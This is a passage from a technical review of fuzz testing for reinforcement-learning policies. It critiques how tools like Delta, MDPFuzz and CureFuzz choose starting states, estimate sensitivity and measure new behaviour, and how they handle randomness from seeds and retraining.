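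He et al. set δ to zero throughout, so any advantage counts. They tried three training methods for the challenger and chose BCQ because it led to the most flagged starts. BCQ keeps the challenger close to actions that appear in the log. They tested Delta on Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and two walking tasks, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D.

| Environment | Mean return, policy | Mean return, challenger | Starts flagged by Delta | Starts flagged by best rival |
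|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 72 |
| Mountain Car | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,959 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 3,869 |
| Hopper | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,150 |

Delta flagged an average of 2,518 starting states per environment, but the counts varied too widely for the average to mean much. It found 34% to 92% more than the best competing method in each environment, with an average of 50.2% more.

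The 50.2% gain comes from comparing Delta with MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and GMT, which generates starts with a diffusion model. All four tools used the same challenger and the same rule for flagging a start, so the comparison measures only how well each tool chose starts. Delta's lead is unsurprising because it gives priority to starts where the challenger has already done better, while the other three were designed to find crashes. The result does not show that a challenger is a better oracle than a failure condition or a relaxation.

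With the threshold at zero, a flag can also mean very little. In Mountain Car, each step subtracts one point from the return, so Delta flags a start if the challenger reaches the hilltop just one step sooner in a drive of about 130 steps. Acrobot produced the most flags even though the challenger's average return there was slightly lower than the policy's, a difference within the margin of error. Two policies of similar quality will each do better from some starts. The number of flags therefore partly reflects how often the two policies behave differently, and a tester who wants to find serious shortcomings should set δ above zero.

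Cart Pole is a special case because no challenger can beat a perfect score. In every flagged run, the policy therefore dropped the pole or ran out of track, and a failure condition would have caught this anyway. A flag also does not show that the start was solvable. For example, if the policy lasts 150 steps and the challenger lasts 180, Delta flags the start although both failed.

The absence of flags also doesn't show that a policy is good. He et al. say that if the challenger cannot beat the policy, this is evidence that the policy is close to optimal. This overstates the evidence, because the challenger learned from the policy's behaviour and may have inherited its weaknesses. He et al. acknowledge elsewhere that if the first two hours of testing missed part of the environment, the challenger may be poorly trained there and Delta may overlook real problems.

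Delta's basic rule also assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic. In that case, one run from each start is enough, and a higher return proves that the policy could have done better. If either is random, the challenger may have earned a higher return by luck. With a threshold of zero, Delta could flag a start even if the challenger were an identical copy of the policy.

For noisy environments, He and colleagues run each policy five times from every start and flag the start only if a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the returns by rank, gives a p-value below 0.05. On a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, Delta flagged 88 starts and the best rival flagged 32. Delta flagged 1,739 in the version without wind. The drop is partly because each start now takes ten runs instead of two.

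Some of the 88 flags are probably false alarms. With five runs each, two equally good policies would produce a flag about 4.8% of the time, so chance alone would produce 88 flags in about 1,850 starts. Delta's lead over its rivals suggests that many of the flags are real, but a tester can't estimate how many without knowing how many starts Delta tried.

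## Estimating sensitivity to a small change of starting state

The oracle passes a starting state whether the policy nearly fails from it or succeeds easily, but a small change to the state is more likely to cause a failure in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a fuzzer estimates each starting state's sensitivity, which is how much the return changes when the state changes slightly.

In MDPFuzz, Pang and colleagues estimate sensitivity by comparing two episodes:

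1. Run the policy from the starting state s and record the return, r.
2. Add a small random change Δ to s, run the policy from s + Δ, and record the return, r′.
3. Divide the difference in return by the size of the change:

sensitivity(s) = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. If a Cart Pole policy earns 500 from one start and 180 from another start at a distance of 0.05, the sensitivity is 320 / 0.05 = 6,400. If the policy earns 500 from both, the sensitivity is 0.

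When the fuzzer picks a corpus entry to mutate, each entry's chance of selection is its sensitivity divided by the total for the corpus. In a corpus of three entries with sensitivities of 0, 200 and 600, the chances are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. MDPFuzz calculates an entry's sensitivity only once, when the entry joins the corpus, so one unrepresentative neighbour affects that entry's chances for the rest of the test.

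### Dividing by the size of the change

In their replication, Mazouni and Gotlieb define sensitivity as the difference in return alone, |r − r′|. If every Δ has the same length, this does not affect selection, because dividing all the weights by the same number leaves their proportions unchanged.

The plain difference and the ratio can rank starts differently when the changes vary in length. Suppose one start loses 20 points after a change of 0.01 and another loses 20 points after a change of 0.1. The plain difference ranks them equally, while the ratio gives 2,000 and 200, so the fuzzer picks the more fragile start ten times as often. That is sensible if the return falls at a steady rate, since the fragile start would then lose 200 points at a distance of 0.1. It makes less sense if the return drops abruptly at a boundary between passing and failing, because the loss is then about the same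 however long the step across the boundary was.

The lengths vary more, relative to their mean, when fewer numbers describe the starting state. If the noise on each number is independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the length is about half its mean for Lunar Lander's two numbers and under 4% of its mean for a list as long as CARLA's 406. The choice of definition would therefore matter much more in Lunar Lander.

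### One neighbour out of many

A single neighbour tests only one direction, and the policy may be fragile in another. If the return changes smoothly with the starting state, the slope along a random direction averages 42% of the steepest slope in Cart Pole, whose state has four numbers, and only 12% in the humanoid task, whose state has 47. This would not affect selection if every start's slope were reduced by the same proportion, but the slope along any one direction can be anything from zero to the steepest, so two equally fragile starts can get very different weights.

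One way to estimate sensitivity is to try several neighbouring starting states and average the results. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tested trained policies on simulated control tasks and covered every dimension of the state. They used one perturbation for each number in the state, each 0.0001 away from the original. They tracked how the gaps grew over 1,000 steps, and repeated this from 20 starting states. Every ten steps, they shrank the gaps again and set them at right angles to one another, because otherwise all the perturbations would have drifted towards the direction of fastest growth.

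They wanted to measure a policy's overall stability, so 20 starting states were enough. But a fuzzer has to score thousands of entries, and running 47 extra episodes for each would use most of its budget.

Estimating sensitivity adds many episodes to a run, because MDPFuzz needs at least one extra episode for every start in the initial sample and every mutant it keeps. Mazouni and Gotlieb gave their fuzzers a budget of 5,000 tests and an initial sample of 1,000 starts, so scoring the sample takes 1,000 extra episodes, equivalent to a fifth of the budget. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran an updated MDPFuzz and random testing for 12 hours each on Mountain Car. MDPFuzz completed about 446,000 test cases and random testing about 627,000. The sensitivity runs may explain part of that gap, although selecting entries and maintaining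 a corpus also take time.

The fuzzer could avoid some of these sensitivity runs. Whenever it mutates an entry, it runs the policy from a nearby start and records the return, which is all the formula needs. It could use each mutant to update the parent's sensitivity without any extra runs, but the published algorithm does not do this. The algorithm also checks only the mutants for failures, so a crash during a sensitivity run affects the weight but does not go on the list of failures.

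### Mixed units

In Cart Pole, ‖Δ‖ combines changes in position, velocity and angle as if they had the same unit, so the sensitivity depends on the units the programmer chose. If the change of 0.05 in the earlier example was a tilt in radians, the sensitivity was 6,400. In degrees, the same tilt is about 2.9, and the sensitivity falls to 112 for the same policy and episodes.

A tester can avoid this by dividing each change by the width of that number's permitted range:

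‖Δ‖ scaled = √( Σ (Δᵢ / wᵢ)² )

where wᵢ is the width of the range for number i. In the ranges that Lin and colleagues used for Cart Pole, a shift of 0.05 in the cart's position covers about 3% of the range, while a tilt of 0.05 radians covers 48%. The unscaled formula treats them as equally small.

Scaling makes the result depend on the chosen ranges instead. The same shift in the cart's position counts as 18 times smaller with Lin and colleagues' widened range than with the default one. Scaling also doesn't help with labels such as Bipedal Walker's terrain types, where changing type 0 to type 4 counts as four times as large a change as changing it to type 1. It would make more sense to count how many terrain entries changed. If none changed, ‖Δ‖ is zero and the ratio is undefined, so the program has to draw again.

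### Cliffs and chaos

Near a boundary between passing and failing, the ratio has no upper limit. The Cart Pole start that scored 6,400 with a neighbour at a distance of 0.05 would score 640,000 if a neighbour at a distance of 0.0005 also returned 180. If the corpus held two other entries that scored 200 and 600, the fuzzer would then pick this start 99.9% of the time.

Using smaller changes throughout does not solve the problem. If the tester halves the length of Δ, about half as many starts have their neighbour on the other side of the boundary, but each of those starts scores twice as high. As Δ shrinks, the fuzzer therefore concentrates on fewer entries.

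The ratio can also become very large without any boundary. Young and Pugeault took a trained policy for a simulated walking robot and changed the torso's starting angle by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The policy and simulator were both deterministic, but the runs clearly separated after about 50 steps and ended with noticeably different total rewards.

In a chaotic system, a tiny gap between two runs grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. If the starting states differ by Δ, the gap after t steps is roughly ‖Δ‖e^(λt), until the runs are as far apart as the task allows. Suppose λ is 0.1 per step. Making Δ ten times smaller then delays the separation by only about 23 steps (ln 10 / 0.1). In a 1,000-step episode, the two runs still spend nearly all their time apart, so the difference in return barely shrinks, and the ratio of that difference to ‖Δ‖ grows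 almost tenfold. The ratio stops growing only when Δ is so small that the episode ends before the runs separate.

When a task's motion is chaotic, a tester may learn little about a particular start from its high sensitivity, because most starts would be highly sensitive and the exact values would depend on luck. Young and Pugeault found chaotic motion in all four of their walking and running tasks, with each of three training methods. In the simpler tasks, which included two versions of Cart Pole, policies trained with two of the methods, SAC and TD3, were stable, and small differences died away.

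One measure that avoids extreme values is the share of neighbouring starting states from which the policy fails, which always lies between 0 and 1. The tester runs the policy from, say, 20 random neighbours within a fixed distance and counts the failures, so seven failures give a score of 0.35. This measure needs only the oracle's verdict and still has a clear meaning when the policy is chaotic. However, it takes 20 episodes, and a score of zero is weak evidence of safety. Even if the policy fails from 14% of all neighbours, a sample of 20 will contain no failures about one time in twenty.

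The tester can also look for the smallest change that causes a failure. If the policy passes from s and fails from a state 0.05 away, the tester can run it from the midpoint, keep the half that still has a pass at one end and a failure at the other, and repeat. Five runs locate a boundary to within 0.0016. This gives an easily interpreted result, such as "a shift of 0.02 is enough to make this policy fail". But the result is only an upper limit on the smallest failing change, because a closer failure may lie in another direction, or on the same line if passes and failures alternate.

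### Flat returns

The formula gives a sensitivity of zero whenever both episodes earn the same return, and MDPFuzz never selects an entry with zero weight. In Cart Pole, this applies to every passing start whose neighbour also passes, including those that nearly fail.

The policy that Lin and colleagues tested failed from 0.226% of random starts, so nearly all the weights would be zero in a corpus of 1,000 such starts. There is a 1% to 10% chance that all 1,000 starts and all 1,000 neighbours pass. The total weight is then zero, and the selection rule divides zero by zero.

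Mazouni and Gotlieb ran into this problem in the original MDPFuzz code for Coop Navi. The program calculated the changed starts but never ran the policy from them. When they fixed only the other Coop Navi bug, which had filled the corpus with final states, both episodes began from the same start, so every sensitivity was zero and the program stopped with an error.

The simplest fix is to add a constant to every weight. Adding 100 to the sensitivities of 0, 200 and 600 changes the selection chances to 9%, 27% and 64%. CureFuzz, the fuzzer that produced Delta's test log, gets a similar effect from a formula with several terms. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, define an entry's energy as

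energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

where r is the return, i is a score for how unfamiliar the episode's states are, d is a measure of sensitivity, and α, β and γ are scaling factors. The unfamiliarity score is never negative, so with a positive β the middle term is always at least 1 and every entry has some chance of selection.

CureFuzz measures sensitivity by making one small change to the starting state, running the policy again, and taking d as the distance between the final states of the two episodes, without dividing by the size of the change. This measure can distinguish starting states that earn the same return. For example, if the cart finishes near the middle of the track in one episode and close to the edge in the other, d is large even though both episodes score 500.

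However, different endings may be equally good. Young and Pugeault found this with Dreamer V3, a method that learns a model of its environment. Its Cart Pole policies kept moving around within a high-reward region, and small changes to the start led to very different positions, but the rewards stayed stable. CureFuzz's measure would rate many of these starts as sensitive even though the policies do well from all of them.

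### Fragile starts and failing starts

Sensitivity is how quickly the return changes around a starting state, which is different from how likely the policy is to fail from that state. The table shows four made-up Cart Pole starting states, each with one neighbour at a distance of 0.05.

| Start | Return | Neighbour's return | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pass | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Fragile pass | 500 | 180 | 6,400 |
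| Fragile failure | 180 | 500 | 6,400 |
| Steady failure | 40 | 41 | 20 |

The formula does not depend on whether the return rose or fell, so the fragile pass and the fragile failure get the same weight. The steady failure gets 1/320 of that weight, even though the policy would probably fail from almost every nearby starting state.

This ranking can be useful for a fuzzer because mutating the steady failure would mostly produce more examples of a known problem, while mutating a fragile pass may reveal a new one. But the ranking is misleading for someone who wants to know which starts are dangerous. Ranking by the share of failing neighbours would put the steady failure at the top. CureFuzz's energy formula partly addresses this because the term e^(−αr) gives more weight to starts with low returns, whether or not their neighbours do better.

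Two runs may differ widely by chance even when the true sensitivity to the starting state is zero. For example, a policy might fail in half of all runs from a certain start and from every start near it. A small change of starting state then has no effect on the probability of failure.

It is still unclear whether weighting by sensitivity helps a fuzzer find more failures. Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version that lacked its freshness measure, and Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated that comparison, but both versions selected entries by sensitivity. A similar experiment on CureFuzz removed only the unfamiliarity score. A direct test would run the same fuzzer twice, once with sensitivity weights and once with every entry equally likely to be selected. In their review, Mazouni and colleagues describe uniform selection as common.

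## Separating the starting state from the random-number seed

A policy might earn 480 from one start and 455 from a start right beside it. A tester who has run each start only once can't tell whether the second start is harder or the simulated wind was stronger in that episode.

### Three sources of chance

The first source of randomness is the simulator, which draws random numbers for things like gusts of wind and other drivers' choices. The second is the policy. Pang and colleagues distinguish a deterministic agent, which always takes the action it gives the highest probability, from a stochastic one, which draws an action at random from its probabilities. The third is the training run. Training usually starts from random network weights and tries actions at random, so running the same training program twice produces two different policies.

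When a tester receives a finished policy, the training run is over and only the first two sources still vary. The return of an episode is then

G(s, w),

where s is the starting state and w stands for every random draw that the simulator and the policy make. It plays the same role as Z in the notation of Uesato and colleagues.

Whether a feature of the environment belongs to s or w depends on whether the tester controls it. In Lunar Lander, if the tester sets only the force on the craft, the random-number seed determines the terrain, so the terrain belongs to w. If the tester also chose the terrain, it would belong to s.

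Fixing the seed fixes w only if every random draw comes from a generator that the seed controls. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, studied two systems where the same test can pass once and fail the next time. One is an elevator dispatcher that runs in a deterministic simulator but uses a randomized search to assign elevators to calls. The other is a small wheeled robot. Its results vary mainly because of the platform it runs on, including rounding in the physics engine, the order in which events are processed and delays in messages between programs, and a seed does not control those delays.

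Driving simulators have the same problem. CARLA randomly picks the direction a vehicle takes at an intersection, and Mazouni and Gotlieb know of no way to fully control the simulator's randomness. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the result could change on a re-run.

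### Splitting the variance

Write V(s) for the expected return from s, as before, and σ²(s) for the variance of the return when the tester repeats the same start with new random draws. The law of total variance then says

Var(G) = Var(V(s)) + E[σ²(s)].

The first term is the variance due to the choice of start. The second is the variance due to chance, averaged over starts. A tester can estimate both as follows:

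1. Draw n starts and run each one m times, with a new random-number seed for every episode.
2. For each start, calculate the mean and the sample variance of its m returns.
3. Average the n variances. The result, W, estimates E[σ²(s)].
4. Calculate the sample variance of the n means, B. Each mean still contains some noise, which adds W/m on average, so B − W/m estimates Var(V(s)).

Here is a made-up example with four starts and five runs each.

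| Start | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 | 390 | 420 | 380 | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| B | 400 | 420 | 380 | 440 | 410 | 410 | 500 |
| C | 390 | 370 | 400 | 410 | 380 | 390 | 250 |
| D | 420 | 100 | 410 | 90 | 430 | 290 | 31,750 |

W is 8,188 and B is 3,092, so the estimated variance due to the start is 3,092 − 8,188/5, or about 1,454. That is 15% of the total. (With so few starts, the estimate is very rough.)

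The start still matters. Start D alone supplies 97% of the variance that the formula attributes to chance, because the policy does well from there in some runs and collapses in others. The tester therefore needs to look at the variance of each start as well as the average. Someone who ran each start once and got the results in the first column would have ranked D as the best of the four.

Step 1 calls for a new seed in every episode because shared seeds would distort the result. If the tester used the same five seeds for all four starts, an easy set of draws could raise all four means together. The means would then differ less from one another, and subtracting W/m would remove too much.

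The variance of a pass/fail verdict splits the same way. If p(s) is the probability of failure from s, the variance is Var(p(s)) + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))]. Two policies can both fail in 1% of random episodes for different reasons. One always fails from 1% of the starts and never from the rest, so all its variance comes from the start. The other fails 1% of the time from every start, so all its variance comes from chance. Searching for bad starts can help only with the first. To tell the policies apart, the tester can re-run 100 failures of each from the same starts with new seeds. The first policy will fail all 100 again, and the second about one.

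### Noise in a sensitivity estimate

A fuzzer estimates sensitivity from the difference between two returns, so it can mistake noise for an effect of the start. Suppose the returns from s and from s + Δ have the same mean, and each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation σ of 20. The true sensitivity of the expected return is zero. The difference r − r′ has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28.3, and its average size is

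E|r − r′| = 2σ/√π ≈ 22.6.

At ‖Δ‖ = 0.05, this gives an average false sensitivity of about 451. A real sensitivity of 200 would change the return by only 10 points at that distance, which is hard to detect against such noise. Reducing ‖Δ‖ to 0.025 raises the false sensitivity to about 903, because the noise stays the same while the divisor shrinks.

The sensitivity estimates also vary by chance. In a corpus of 1,000 entries that all have a true sensitivity of zero, the highest estimate would be around 1,900, and the fuzzer would pick that entry about four times as often as an average one.

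Starts with noisier returns get higher weights too. A fuzzer would often rate start D in the table as very sensitive, even if a small change to it had no effect on the distribution of returns. That rating may still be useful, since a start with erratic results deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the policy is fragile to small changes in position or speed.

Averaging reduces the noise slowly. To bring the false sensitivity down from 451 to 45, the tester would have to run each of the two starts 100 times.

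### Running both episodes on the same draws

A cheaper remedy is to run both episodes with the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. If the same gusts blow at the same moments in both episodes, much of their effect cancels out in the difference. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference over M such pairs. In the notation used here, with G for the return from s and G′ for the return from s + Δ, it is

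(1/M) × (Var(G) + Var(G′) − 2 Cov(G, G′)).

The covariance is zero with independent draws but usually positive with shared draws, which lowers the variance. In the example above, a correlation of 0.9 between the two returns would lower the false sensitivity from 451 to 143. A correlation of 0.99 would lower it to 45 with two episodes, whereas independent draws would need 200.

Pang and colleagues' published algorithm for estimating sensitivity runs the two episodes one after the other and includes no step to reset the seed between them. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but Bipedal Walker and CARLA are partly random, so their weights may contain a good deal of noise.

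A pair of runs that share a seed measures the effect of changing the starting state under only one set of random draws. To estimate the effect on the expected return, the tester should repeat the pair under several seeds, average the signed differences in return, and then take the absolute value of that average. If the tester takes absolute values first, positive and negative differences cannot cancel, and noise will again look like sensitivity to the starting state.

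Common random numbers can stop working for two reasons. One is that the draws no longer match between episodes. Most programs take random numbers from a single sequence, in the order they need them. Suppose a walking simulator draws one number for each gust and an extra one whenever a foot slips. If the robot slips one more time in the second episode than in the first, every later gust gets a different number than it did in the first, even though both episodes used the same seed.

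Buffalo and colleagues, who work on disease models, illustrate this with a vaccine that has no effect. The program draws an extra number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. That shifts all the later draws, so the simulated epidemic changes anyway. They fix this by calculating each draw from the seed and a label for the event. In the walking example, the gust at step 40 would get the same number no matter how many times the robot had slipped.

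The other reason is that the episodes diverge. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) compared simulated health programmes and found a weaker correlation for the outcome that the programme changed directly, especially when the programme reached most of the population. Common random numbers reduced the number of simulations needed by a factor of 38 in one case and 3 in another. If the two variances are equal, those savings correspond to correlations of about 0.97 and 0.67. In the chaotic walking tasks of Young and Pugeault, where two runs can separate after about 50 steps, the same gust soon hits two robots in different postures, and little correlation may remain.

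The covariance can even be negative, in which case sharing draws adds noise. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) warns that a reduction is guaranteed only for certain kinds of model, and that the only way to check is to repeat the runs without the technique. But the formula suggests that a tester who has run several pairs can check with less computation, by calculating whether their covariance is positive.

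### Testing under one seed

Many testers avoid the noise by fixing the seed for every episode. Mazouni and Gotlieb did this in Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker so that the same start always gives the same result. Lin and colleagues generated starts under many seeds but ran them all under one. Each start then needs only one episode, and anyone with the same software can reproduce a failure.

The drawback is that a failure found this way has been shown only for that seed. The Lunar Lander failures that Lin and colleagues found presumably come from a single terrain, like those on Mazouni and Gotlieb's map. The problem hardly arises in Cart Pole because its physics involves no random draws after the start, so the seed matters only if the policy draws its actions at random.

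A fixed seed can also hide failures. If a policy fails from a given starting state in 35% of runs, it has a 65% chance of passing under the chosen seed. If it passes, repeating the test with that seed will never reveal the problem.

Repeating the whole search does not separate the effect of the starting state from that of the random-number seed. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated each search with five seeds (three in CARLA), and Lin and colleagues repeated theirs 20 times, but these seeds changed which starts the search tried. The repeats show how much the search depends on luck, but not how the same policy would do from the same starts under different random draws, or how a retrained policy would do.

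To turn a failure under one seed into a failure probability, the tester can re-run it:

1. Keep the starting state exactly as it was. In Gymnasium, a new seed normally draws a new start as well, so the tester has to restore the old one after the reset.
2. Run the policy under k seeds that the search did not use.
3. Divide the number of failures by k.

If the policy fails in seven of 20 new runs, its estimated failure rate from this starting state is 0.35, though 20 runs leave a wide margin of error. The estimate should exclude the original failure, since the tester chose this state because the policy had failed from it. Including that failure would push the estimate up, and the effect would be large with only a few new runs.

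Re-running every failure can take a lot of computation. Valle and colleagues had this problem when cutting long failing tests down to the parts that cause the failure, because each shortened version needs several runs to show whether it still fails. Their faster methods try a shortened version first and do the full set of repeats only when necessary. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the cuts removed events that added randomness but didn't contribute to the failure.

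### Retraining the policy

All of this concerns one finished policy. If the developer trains another with a different seed, it may behave quite differently. For Atari games, *Let's Play Again* (2019) separated the variation between training runs from the variation between repeated evaluations of one trained agent.

Researchers have known about the first kind for years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts two well-known studies. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that accounting for statistical uncertainty erased or reversed several published improvements on a set of Atari games.

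Recent experiments still show this variation. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. With PPO, a widely used training method, 30% of the runs failed on a pendulum swing-up task. On a task where a robot has to stand up, the returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000.

These figures average the return over all of training, so a run that learned slowly scores badly even if its final policy is good. Tanaka and Mahmood also give results for the last 100,000 steps, which are closer to what a tester would receive. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of runs as a share of the possible range of returns. Averaged over 21 tasks, the gap was 33% for PPO and 25% for SAC. It was smaller for two methods that learn a model of the environment, at 11% for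 TD-MPC and 17% for TD-MPC2.

Training results may not be enough to tell which seed produced the better policy. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), policies trained with different seeds had similar training results but reached their goals in 26% to 67% of evaluation episodes. The policy with the highest success rate during training, 46%, had a 53% success rate in evaluation. The policy with the 67% success rate in evaluation had a rate of only 39% during training.

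Other studies found less variation. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average variances between seeds of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in four environments, which correspond to standard deviations of about 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. Those policies learned offline from a fixed set of recordings, so differences in exploration could not contribute to this variation. The averages also cover many training settings, good and bad, and for two of the four methods the more successful settings often varied more between seeds.

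Some of the apparent difference between copies is evaluation noise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested robot-arm policies trained on human demonstrations, in blocks of ten attempts. Two blocks had to differ by about six successes for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Eight successes against two was enough, but six against one was not. The seed did affect one policy type, SmolVLA, by changing whether the arm started to move at all. Another type, Diffusion Policy, was the least repeatable, both between seeds and between repeated runs.

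Copies can also succeed in different ways. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for inserting a peg learned to drop it above the hole and grasp it again. This worked in simulation but often failed on a real robot because it depended on precise timing. The researchers therefore trained several copies, added noise to their actions in simulation, and kept the one that succeeded most often.

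Many studies still do not report this variation. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 of 66 papers discussed neither multiple training runs nor variance.

### Whether failing starts carry over

Two retrained copies of a policy can have the same average return and failure rate but fail from entirely different starting states. The studies of retraining compare overall scores, so they cannot show whether copies fail from the same starting states, and the other evidence on this question is indirect.

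Lin and colleagues trained agents with three different algorithms in each of three environments and plotted the starting states from which they failed. In each environment, the agents shared some solid blocks of failing states, mostly where the task was hardest, and also had scattered failures elsewhere. Blocks that persist across algorithms would probably persist across seeds too, while the scattered failures may be specific to one trained agent. But the comparison relies on plots and doesn't give the share of one agent's failures that another agent repeats.

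The Atari-style tests by Betten and colleagues come closer to a direct answer. When one policy failed from a solvable start, other policies also failed from it 24% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. To tell whether failures carry over from one policy to another, we would also need to know how often those other policies fail from ordinary starts.

Failures do not always persist, even within one training run. Biagiola and Tonella tested the finished policy from starting states where it had failed during training. In the parking and humanoid tasks, this found significantly fewer failures than their own search. The policy had presumably learned to handle many of those states but still had weaknesses elsewhere.

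A simple, direct test would run one copy from the starts where another copy failed. Suppose two copies each fail from 0.2% of random starts, and a tester has 200 failing starts for the first copy. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the second copy would fail from about 0.4 of those 200 starts on average. If it failed from 60, the copies would clearly share a weakness.

In a random environment, the tester should also re-run the first copy from the same 200 starts with new seeds. If the first copy fails only 80 times on the re-run, 60 failures by the second copy mean that most of the weakness carried over. If the first copy fails all 200 times again, 60 failures by the second copy mean that most of the weakness did not carry over.

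## The fuzzing loop and its search for new behaviour

A fuzzer uses sensitivity to choose which corpus entry to mutate next. It also needs a rule for which mutants to keep, because every later test starts from a corpus entry. MDPFuzz bases this choice on a mutant's return and its freshness, meaning how far the states in its episode differ from those of earlier episodes. Pang and colleagues reported that freshness helped their fuzzer find more failures. When Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the experiments, the fuzzer usually found at least as many failures without freshness.

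### How MDPFuzz works

The published algorithm has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of starting states at random and put them in the corpus.
2. Run the policy from each one. Record its return, its sensitivity and its density, a number that is low when the episode is fresh.
3. Pick a corpus entry, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Mutate it and check that the mutant is valid.
5. Run the policy from the mutant for a fixed maximum number of steps, and record the return and the sequence of states.
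6. Calculate the density of that sequence.
7. If the oracle reports a failure, add the mutant to the list of failures.
8. Otherwise, add the mutant to the corpus if its return is lower than its parent's or its density is below a threshold, τ. Estimate the sensitivity of each mutant that joins.
9. Go back to step 3 until the time runs out.

The return rule lets the fuzzer approach a failure in small steps. Suppose a driving policy earns 90 points from one starting state and 84 from a mutant of that state. The mutant joins the corpus because its return is lower, and the policy may earn 71 from one of its mutants in turn. A mutant from which the policy earns 95 joins only if its episode shows new behaviour.

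In Cart Pole, the return rule never adds a mutant to the corpus, because all passing episodes earn the same return and failing mutants go on the failure list. Without freshness, the corpus does not change after the initial sample.

The fuzzer never mutates failing mutants because they don't join the corpus. Their parents stay in the corpus, though, and a parent close to a failure boundary tends to have high sensitivity. The fuzzer may therefore pick that parent repeatedly and find many nearly identical failures, so the failure count can be much higher than the number of separate weaknesses.

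### Measuring freshness

A fuzzer can measure freshness by comparing a new episode with every earlier one to find the closest match, but this becomes slow as episodes accumulate. Pang and colleagues timed it on CARLA, using episodes of 100 states with 17 numbers per state. Comparing one new episode with 1,000 stored episodes took 54 seconds, and with 3,000 it took 157 seconds. Their fuzzer took only about 12 seconds per mutant in total, so these comparisons would soon have taken up most of the testing time.

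MDPFuzz instead fits a probability density to the episodes so far. A new episode with a low density is unlike most earlier ones, so it counts as new behaviour. On the same CARLA task, this took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier episodes.

An episode of 100 states with 17 numbers each has 1,700 numbers, too many to fit a density to directly. The Markov property makes the problem smaller. If the policy is fixed, the next state depends only on the current one, so the density of a whole sequence is the density of its first state multiplied by the density of each next state given the one before:

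p(s₀, s₁, …, s₉₉) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The product has 99 factors, from t = 0 to t = 98. The formula uses only two densities, one for single states (17 numbers each in CARLA) and one for pairs of consecutive states (34 numbers each).

MDPFuzz represents each of the two with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a density as a sum of K bell-shaped clusters:

p(s) = Σ φₖ N(s; μₖ, Σₖ)

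Here μₖ is the centre of cluster k, Σₖ describes its spread, φₖ is its weight, and N is the normal density. Pang and colleagues used ten clusters.

The usual way to fit a mixture, called expectation-maximization, goes back over all the data whenever new data arrive. MDPFuzz uses an online version, DynEM, which keeps running totals and calculates the centres, spreads and weights from them. In the standard form of such an update,

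new total = (1 − γ) × old total + γ × contribution of the new data.

Pang and colleagues set γ to 0.01. If γ stays constant, older data in the mixture lose weight with each update. After 500 updates, the original totals carry less than 1% of the weight, so the fuzzer could treat behaviour from early in the test as new again.

Pang and colleagues give an example with a density threshold of 0.01. A new episode has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer adds its starting state to the corpus. The fuzzer then updates the mixtures, which raises the episode's density to 0.048. Similar episodes will now have densities above the threshold, so the fuzzer will add their starting states only if the return falls.

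### Why the density is unstable

Multiplying 99 factors tends to produce extreme values, so the density changes less gradually than the example suggests. Leaving aside the first state, 99 factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and 99 factors of 1.1 give about 12,500. The first result is far below the threshold of 0.01 and the second is more than a million times the threshold, although the factors differ by only 0.2.

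The product of 99 factors is below 0.01 when their geometric mean is below 0.955. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 raises this limit only to 1. The limit also depends on episode length. With a threshold of 0.01, it is 0.985 for the 300-state episodes that Pang and colleagues used in Bipedal Walker.

The density also depends on the units. Measuring every number in a CARLA state in units 1% larger would multiply the density of a 100-state episode by 1.01^1,700, or about 22 million. A threshold of 0.01 therefore has no fixed meaning, and there is no reason to expect it to suit different tasks.

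Deterministic tasks add another problem because the current state fixes the next one exactly. The true density of the next state is therefore infinite at one point and zero everywhere else. A fitted mixture spreads this density out, but the factors can become more extreme as the fit gets closer.

A tester could average the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying them. The two examples above would then score −0.105 and 0.095, and scores would no longer become more extreme with episode length. Changing the units would shift every episode's average by about the same amount, so the tester could set the threshold relative to the scores in the corpus, for example at their 10th percentile.

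### The original results

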